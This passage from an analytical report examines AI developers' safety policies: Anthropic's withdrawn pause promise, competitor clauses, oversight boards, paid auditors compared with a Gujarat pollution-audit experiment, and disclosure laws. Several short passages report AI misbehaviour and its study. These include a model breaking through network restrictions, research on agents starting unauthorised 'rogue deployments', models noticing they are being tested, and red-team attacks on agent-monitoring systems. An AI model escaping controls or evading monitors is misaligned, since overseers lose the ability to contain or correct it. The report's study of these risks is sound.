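Neither promise to delay applies when the race is close and one rival is careless, which is when the pressure to cut safety is greatest. More competitors also make the second promise less likely to apply. If each of four rivals had an 80 per cent chance of being careful, independently of the others, the chance that all four were careful would be only 41 per cent. Even if all four were careful, the promise would apply only if Anthropic had strong evidence of it.

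Anthropic has also changed the threshold that triggers these promises. In version 3.1, from April, one way to cross it was for AI progress to be twice as fast as it would be without AI's help. In July Anthropic added that progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much. Suppose a measure of ability would rise by 5 points a year without AI's help, and its fastest sustained rise before AI contributed much was 10 points a year. A rise of 12 points a year would now meet the April threshold of 10 but not the July threshold of 20. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and that AI might only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere. That is a sensible reason, but the change also makes a delay harder to trigger.

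An earlier change came at a more awkward time. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a lower threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so it had not simply avoided the work, but it did drop a requirement that it might soon have had to meet.

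### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that a careful developer that pauses alone can make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. The company says that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew the promise before it had to decide whether to pause.

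When it announced the change, Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It could no longer show through its tests that biological risks were low, but it could not show that they were high either, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The federal government had also done little about AI safety. Some of the protection Anthropic had expected to need was beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the highest of its own security levels was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

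Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He writes that the old promise distorted Anthropic's assessments. Announcing that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a very damaging pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. Even so, his account is some of the most direct evidence that competition can weaken safety claims, because he was involved in the assessments and had no obvious reason to invent the pressure.

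Karnofsky concludes that a company will be more honest about its models if honesty does not automatically force it to stop. Gallagher, who writes about the work of the watchdog group the Midas Project, cites the same pressure in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as a reason not to let companies judge themselves. Gallagher thinks the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. Both conclusions could be right, because removing the automatic stop makes it easier for a company to admit that a model is dangerous, but the admission then has fewer consequences.

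Karnofsky also argues that public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to build much stronger filters to block help with biological weapons, because it gave the many departments involved a clear common goal. The new policy requires a published list of such targets. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of them in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways past those filters. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme combined. This supports Karnofsky's argument, although Anthropic chose the target and judged the result.

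GovAI's Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted more scrutiny than publishing a worrying report. They also criticise the company for letting people believe the old promise was binding. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety fell behind. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for this impression. Williams and Freund nevertheless came to prefer an honest admission to a promise Anthropic would not keep.

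Anthropic had options between promising an open-ended pause and promising nothing. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required board approval before releasing very capable models. It could also have promised a limited delay, such as two months, which would not have let rivals get years ahead.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames the industry for the pressure that Anthropic describes. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. He argues that companies could have avoided the race by pushing to turn their voluntary promises into law. That criticism is less fair to Anthropic than to most of its rivals because Anthropic supported California's SB 53, though that law did not require any company to pause.

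### Competitor clauses at other companies

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) took competitors' models into account or appeared to.

OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to prove that it does. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so these conditions may have changed.

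A commitment to stay more protective than a careless rival may not mean much. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of attacks and the rival's stop 80 per cent. OpenAI could let its own fall to 85 per cent and still be the safer of the two, but 15 attacks in every 100 would succeed instead of one. The strength of the commitment therefore depends largely on what OpenAI would count as a meaningful increase in risk.

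Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but still said it might lower the security of a model whose abilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies released equally dangerous models, each model could fall below the threshold because the other existed. Meta has since published a more detailed framework and may no longer use this definition.

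xAI is not among the six, but its record shows that a company can avoid a commitment without a competitor clause. In August 2025 it set a limit on dishonesty: it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 per cent and said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

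OpenAI also relied on its interpretation of a rule. In February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cyberattacks, which appeared to require safeguards against the model misbehaving. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the wording was clear. Reinterpreting a rule requires no public announcement, unlike using OpenAI's competitor clause.

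### Does matching a rival add little risk?

The argument for competitor clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. A company that keeps the safeguard pays for it and annoys some legitimate customers, while attackers use a rival's model. A model's marginal risk is how much it adds to the total danger. This can be a reasonable measure, but Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

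To use the argument honestly, a company must establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that reducing its own would add little risk. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of being right on each point, it would be right on all three only about half the time. Companies struggle to judge even their own models. Anthropic, for example, had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold when it released the model with stronger protection. Judging a competitor's model is harder still, because the competitor may exaggerate the model's ability or keep some of its safeguards secret.

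Even with perfect information, the argument works for deliberate misuse only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Suppose 100 people a year want help with an attack. Seventy know about the rival's unprotected model and use it, and the other 30 know only the famous product, whose safeguards stop them. If its developer removes those safeguards to match the rival, the number who get help rises from 70 to 100. The increase would be zero only if all 100 had already found the rival's model.

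The argument is much weaker for accidents, such as bad medical advice or a conversation that worsens someone's mental illness. The people harmed are using whichever model they already have rather than looking for the most dangerous one, so the harm grows with the number of users.

Suppose a model without a safeguard causes serious harm in one conversation in a million, and the safeguard reduces this to one in ten million. A careless developer handles 100 million conversations a day and a careful one handles 900 million.

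| | Harm from the careless developer, per day | Harm from the larger developer, per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger developer keeps its safeguard | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Larger developer matches its rival | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The larger developer could truthfully say it was no worse than its competitor, but its decision would have made the total harm more than five times as large.

Risks from models that escape human control also add up. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of control. A second such model would roughly double that chance, and five would raise it to about 4.9 per cent if their risks were independent. Escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

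Small changes can also accumulate. If ten companies in turn raised the total risk by 5 per cent, each could call its own contribution small, but the risk would end up 63 per cent higher. Williams and colleagues therefore do not think the industry should accept these clauses as good practice without much more scrutiny. They do not rule out every use, since an extra filter on one model may do little good if anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards and attackers already prefer it.

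Anthropic now gives a different reason for not pausing alone, arguing that it would lose its influence over safety. This could be true even if its own models added a lot of risk. The claim is harder to test because it depends on what Anthropic would do with that influence and how its rivals would respond to a pause.

### The pauses and the withheld model

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety framework. Several companies slowed down in other ways during 2026, and some of those decisions are more informative than others.

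OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September came after an internal model broke through its network restrictions. The incident forced the decision, and another public failure so soon after the attack on Hugging Face would have been expensive. OpenAI has not said how much the pause cost. The pause is evidence that the company will stop when its controls have visibly failed, but not that it would stop because a test suggested a future danger.

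Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more, because it gave up sales of a finished or nearly finished model. But OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it withheld one version without staying at that level of ability for long. The delay may still have been worthwhile if the company used it to improve its safeguards. Customers could not tell how much of the wait was for safety rather than ordinary improvements.

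Anthropic's decision in November is better evidence of voluntary restraint. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is usually the first stage in making a model. Anthropic first wanted to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

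Accounts of the decision differ. Scripps News described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would reduce sales sooner than a delay in training would. As a hypothetical example, if the next model would bring in $300 million a week more than the current one, a six-week training delay would cost $1.8 billion in sales, or about a tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

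Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, but the company was under some outside pressure. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy, and that Tegmark had criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Five days later, Axios reported on the company's powerful unreleased models. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to protect its models from theft, though this explains its security work better than its alignment work.

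HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, again citing the Financial Times, reports that the shares rose 8 per cent to $99 on the day of the announcement. Other news could have moved the price, but the rise does not support the fear that shareholders would immediately punish a short delay.

The delay was still in effect in early December, and Anthropic said it might extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, the company had used the freedom it kept to pause whenever it chose. But outsiders could not have predicted the delay from the policy, and they cannot count on another one when a rival is closer to overtaking Anthropic.

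### Proposals to slow the whole industry

A delay puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its competitors delay too. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the need to pace development and promised to match that commitment. Neither company promised in September to slow down alone, so they committed to much less than the essay's title might suggest.

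The November delay went further than Anthropic's September commitment. Amodei announced it in a second part of the essay, where he also called for legislation. Mathur reports that Amodei wants companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model, and regulators to be able to block training as well as releases. He also proposes limits on using AI to build more capable AI. Rules like these would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which would address the problem it gives as its reason for not pausing alone.

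Anthropic's earlier lobbying complicates this picture. In October the company was criticized over a leaked draft bill that it had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes the objection of one critic, Nathan Calvin, that the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political support, including the delay of Mythos, its dispute with the Pentagon and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the losses were substantial but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice. The best test of Anthropic's commitment to the November proposals will be whether it still supports them when Congress considers an actual bill.

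### Who inside a company can enforce a promise

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The law protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it doesn't specify how much they should give up. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so the people most likely to be harmed by a broken safety promise usually can't.

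Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to add pressure from people without a financial stake in the company. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would gain the power to choose a majority of the board. The trustees appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Anthropic also said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

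The trust has less power over individual models. Under Anthropic's July policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the trust. They need both bodies to approve a risk report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. The board and the trust can therefore veto the kind of reasoning that Williams and colleagues criticise, but only if management acknowledges relying on it.

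Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. The board must approve changes to the policy, but the trust only has to be consulted. If Anthropic followed its rules, the board approved removing the pause commitment.

OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the operating company and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee, led by Kolter, can require safeguards or stop a release, under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. On paper, the committee has more power over individual models than Anthropic's trust does. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this power matters in practice, because if OpenAI's managers withhold a model, they may have made the decision themselves, followed the committee's orders or expected it to object.

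The clearest use of a board's power at either company came in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. They had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make the dismissal last against opposition from the staff, investors and business partners the company depended on.

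Staff can also press a company to be more careful. Anthropic gives its board quarterly updates on staff reports of suspected breaches of its policy, and it promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see the full risk reports. Now at least 200 employees receive them. Anthropic says it narrowed access because some of the information was too sensitive for a growing company. As a result, fewer people can compare the public version with the complete evidence.

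An employee who resigns can draw attention to a problem but gives up any direct influence over it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, left in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded his team. That month, journalists revealed that departing employees risked losing their shares if they criticised the company, and OpenAI dropped the restriction. Even without such a rule, owning many shares can discourage an employee from criticising the company, because a warning that lowers the share price loses the employee money. Shares can also make it easier to leave, once the employee is free to sell them.

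## Outside testers and auditors

Outsiders can check a developer's safety claims more independently than its own employees can, but they usually know less, and the developer controls most of what they need to see.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

An outsider can test a model, review a company's report or audit the company's conduct. Testers who get a model to write a working cyberattack have proved that it can, but a failed attempt proves much less, because the testers may have had too little time or an earlier version of the model. A reviewer judges whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. Reviewers can find gaps in the argument without access to the model, but they usually have to trust the developer's data. An auditor compares what the company did with a written standard, such as the company's own safety framework.

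Suppose a developer promises to filter out requests for help with pathogens. A tester might find that 3 per cent of these requests get past the filter. A reviewer might notice that the developer tested the filter only in English. An auditor might discover from the developer's records that staff switched the filter off for nine days to please a large customer. A developer that hired only the auditor would not learn about the other two faults.

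People often call all of this "auditing", which makes modest checks sound thorough. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tried to correct that impression. METR had run informal trials with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, but no formal arrangement guaranteed it access. The post quotes METR's predecessor, ARC, which wrote of its GPT-4 tests that it could not reliably judge the released model's dangerous abilities without testing the final version and doing its own additional training on it.

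### Who pays the testers and who lets them in

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, use public money to test models. They can consult officials who know how real weapons and cyberattacks work, but they have relied on voluntary agreements to see models before release. Commercial testers, such as the security company Irregular, sell their services to developers. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result.

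| Tester | Main source of money | Access before release | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, CAISI | Taxpayers | Whatever the developer agrees to | By the institute, within its confidentiality agreements |
| METR | Donors | Ten working days for Mythos 5.1 | By METR, though some earlier agreements required the company's approval |
| Apollo Research | Charitable grants at first | Sometimes only a few days | Often in the developer's system card |
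| Irregular | Customers, including developers, and investors | Set by contract | Often in the developer's system card |

A developer chooses who sees its unreleased models and for how long. Too little time can leave a tester with nothing to report. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, briefly tested an early version. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without many more experiments.

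METR has tried harder than most to avoid depending on developers for money. It takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. The AI Security Institute is one of its donors, and the European Union's AI Office pays it for technical help. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. A developer could therefore do little to harm METR financially. But METR relies on companies for a lot of free use of their models, and a developer could still refuse to give it access.

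METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

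No company could veto the public report, but each could remove or disguise its own private information. Each could also leave the study without any announcement before approving the use of that information, so readers cannot tell whether another company took part and withdrew. METR admits that it was less willing to challenge what companies removed because it wanted to keep good relations with them. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although customers would need such comparisons to reward the safest one.

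Developers of open models have less control over who tests their models, because anyone can download them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Alibaba models that METR ran without either company's involvement. Such a test shows what a model can do, but not how its developer uses it internally or whether the developer follows its own rules.

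### What one outside review established

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the report using unpublished material from Anthropic, and published its findings on 8 May.

Anthropic had based part of its argument on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because too few people had taken part. If none of 20 randomly chosen employees thinks a model can replace a researcher, for example, as many as 14 per cent of the whole staff could still think so. The answer choices were also too broad, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one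 missing answer as a "no". Its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

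The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion but not how Anthropic reached it. It cannot show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it when it released the model, because some of the evidence that persuaded METR came later. In this review, METR did not assess the rest of the risk report or audit whether staff had followed the company's safety procedures.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes. That version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR recommended the original review to readers because that review covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. If a company corrected whatever a reviewer found and published only a review of the corrected text, readers would not learn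 how well the company had judged the risk by itself.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants had been required to hire auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

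Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random |
| Payment | By the plant, about 24,000 rupees | From a central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
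| Back-checks (repeat measurements by independent engineers) | None that affected the auditor | 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Under the usual system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than an implausibly low reading from a dirty factory. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent, less likely to report falsely in this way.

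Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under the two systems, so the new system had not simply attracted more honest firms. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because of cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could pay its auditor on the side for a good report. Back-checks would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient firm.

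### What carries over to AI

Gujarat already required auditors to have a licence, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and could revoke their licence for filing false reports. False reporting was still widespread while plants chose and paid their own auditors. A law that requires AI auditors to be qualified and independent on paper could fail for the same reason.

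Suppose an AI auditor earns $400,000 in profit on each yearly audit, and an unfavourable report lowers its chance of being rehired from 90 to 40 per cent. An honest but unfavourable report would then cost it an expected $200,000 the following year. If developers paid into a pool and a public body assigned the auditors, that cost would disappear.

A pool of money would not be enough for organisations like METR, which already take no fees from developers. A company that dislikes a review can refuse them access next time, and that risk can influence them much as a threat to stop paying would. The public body would also need the power to decide which testers get access.

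Back-checks are harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutants at the same place, usually within a couple of weeks. Testers can repeat an AI evaluation if the developer keeps the exact version of the model, but two skilled teams may bring out different abilities. Nobody has reliably measured the chance of a catastrophe, so there is nothing to check an auditor's estimate against. It would make sense to pay auditors for accuracy when they count refused requests or check whether a test took place before a release, but not when they judge the overall risk.

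The number of companies also matters. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked for the plants, whereas only a few companies build frontier models and few organisations can assess them. If four auditors served six developers, each auditor would soon assess the same developer again, even with random assignment, and might also hope to sell that developer other services.

Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could punish plants, in some cases by ordering the power company to cut off their electricity. An honest report on an AI model may change little if nobody has the authority to act on it. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The experiment is good evidence that who chooses and pays auditors can affect their honesty, but it doesn't show how much a similar reform would change AI audits.

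### The arrangements of 2026

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits. Companies and legislators have since promised or proposed several kinds of outside scrutiny, but most of these still let the developer choose who carries them out.

Anthropic selects its own external reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Anthropic must obtain a full review only if a risk report both covers a model above the company's threshold for automated AI research and omits so much from its public version that readers cannot meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic has judged Mythos 5.1 to be below that threshold, so METR's reviews so far were not required under this rule. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August report. METR still published reviews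 of two sections of that report, on 20 October and 5 November.

Reviewers judge whether the report gives enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether Anthropic had good reasons for what it removed from the public version, but the policy sets no pass mark. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved must have no close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days and bars them only from disclosing confidential information, so they can criticise the company's conduct. But they may receive the report up to a week after the board does, by which time the chief executive has already approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having reviews finished before the board considers a report.

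Anthropic also promises to have an outside party check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This is closer to an audit, but the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company instead of waiting for a finished report. The pledges set no common standard for who the evaluators should be or what they should check. METR has already done similar work at both companies. In March, before the pledges, it described an exercise in which one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found new weaknesses in three weeks. Both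 exercises found faults that reading a system card would probably not have revealed, but neither could show what happens during the rest of the year.

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. The governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Starting in 2028, the law requires a yearly audit of every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million.

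The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's usual system. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment must not depend on the result. These rules stop a developer from openly buying a good report, but an auditor with a reputation for leniency could still win more business. The law does not provide for back-checks.

The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass more easily than one with a demanding one. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, describe any important failures to comply and list the conflicts of interest of everyone involved. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It can remove trade secrets and information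 that would endanger security from the copy, but must explain what kind of information it removed and why.

In July, DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois law as the only American AI law to require outside audits. A draft bill in Congress would require large developers to hire auditors from organisations that the federal government licenses and oversees. Developers would still choose their auditor, but a lenient organisation could presumably lose its licence. Virginia has told officials to study a similar system.

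California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered developers a defence against some lawsuits if they obtained voluntary certification for their AI systems. The state's attorney general would approve private organisations to certify systems, each under its own rules. Developers could choose among these organisations, which might then compete by offering easier certification. The attorney general's power to withdraw approval was meant to limit that risk. A second Californian bill from 2025, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. This would help buyers find out about bad auditors, though the bill would not by itself require anyone to hire a competent one.

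On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Its value will depend largely on what the auditors examine. A company could say it had an outside auditor whether it hired specialists to test its safeguards for months or bought a certificate like those on its trust page.

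### Objections and replies

Critics argue that outsiders depend too heavily on the companies they examine. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR explained that its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 relied partly on the company's answers to a checklist. Those answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, but a dishonest company could have answered falsely. The Illinois law partly addresses this problem by entitling auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. But a developer can still make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking.

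Developers have security reasons to limit access. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but every outsider with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another target. Having auditors work on the developer's premises reduces this risk while still letting them see the evidence.

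A shortage of experts is harder to solve. Anthropic says in its policy that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the kind of review it wants. One organisation, METR, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, tested both companies' monitoring systems by attacking them, and investigated the attack on Hugging Face. It also developed an early version of the approach behind many companies' safety frameworks. If METR's methods miss a problem, several of the industry's outside checks may miss it too. More funding should help, and ordinary auditors could take over work that needs little knowledge of AI, such as checking whether a company kept its records or held a promised meeting. But more experts will not help much if developers refuse to give them access.

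Outside approval can also create false confidence. Suppose half of all safety claims are sound, and a reviewer approves 95 per cent of the sound ones but also 80 per cent of the unsound ones. Approval then raises the chance that a claim is sound only from 50 to 54 per cent, although a customer who sees the reviewer's name may feel much more certain. If the reviewer approved only 30 per cent of the unsound claims, approval would raise the chance to 76 per cent. Customers need to know how often a reviewer objects. METR's approval is more informative because METR publicly criticised the evidence in the February report even though it agreed with the conclusion.

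Finally, audits can favour large companies, since a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Illinois exempts companies below its revenue threshold, which protects most start-ups but also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. Companies above the threshold could lose more money waiting for a review than they pay for it, unless their rivals had to wait too.

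## Laws that require safety disclosures

When disclosure is voluntary, each developer decides how much its customers and rivals learn about its safety practices. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to disclose some of this information. The laws mostly require documents that the leading companies already published, but a company can now break the law by ignoring its own document.

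California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law to require safety disclosures from frontier AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act repeats much of SB 53 word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The final act also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts,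 according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

The EU's AI Act imposes some duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and more on developers of the most powerful models, those classed as having "systemic risk". A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

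The table compares the main duties, using the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the European texts.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
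| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties normally starting at 10²⁵ calculations |
| Published | Safety framework; with each new model, summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers | The same, but the framework must go into detail | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of the framework and risk report where needed to assess or reduce risk |
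| Regulator only | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports | The same | Technical documents on request; under the Code, the full framework and risk reports; incident reports |
| What companies may withhold from the public | Trade secrets; details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |
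| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same emergencies | "Without undue delay"; the Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

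In both states, frontier developers with less revenue have to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports.

These rules now require a large developer to publish its risk summaries no later than the day it makes a new frontier model available to others. Some of the overdue system cards of 2025, including xAI's for Grok 4, would have missed this deadline. SB 53 has an exception for models that a company shares mainly to develop or evaluate them, but Google would have struggled to use it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the public could already try the model.

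SB 53 requires companies to publish summaries of the assessments their own frameworks call for, but it does not specify which tests they must run. A company whose framework calls for only two tests therefore has only two results to summarize. As the theory of disclosure predicts, a duty to publish without a duty to test can make testing less attractive. The AI Act avoids part of this problem by requiring developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate those models.

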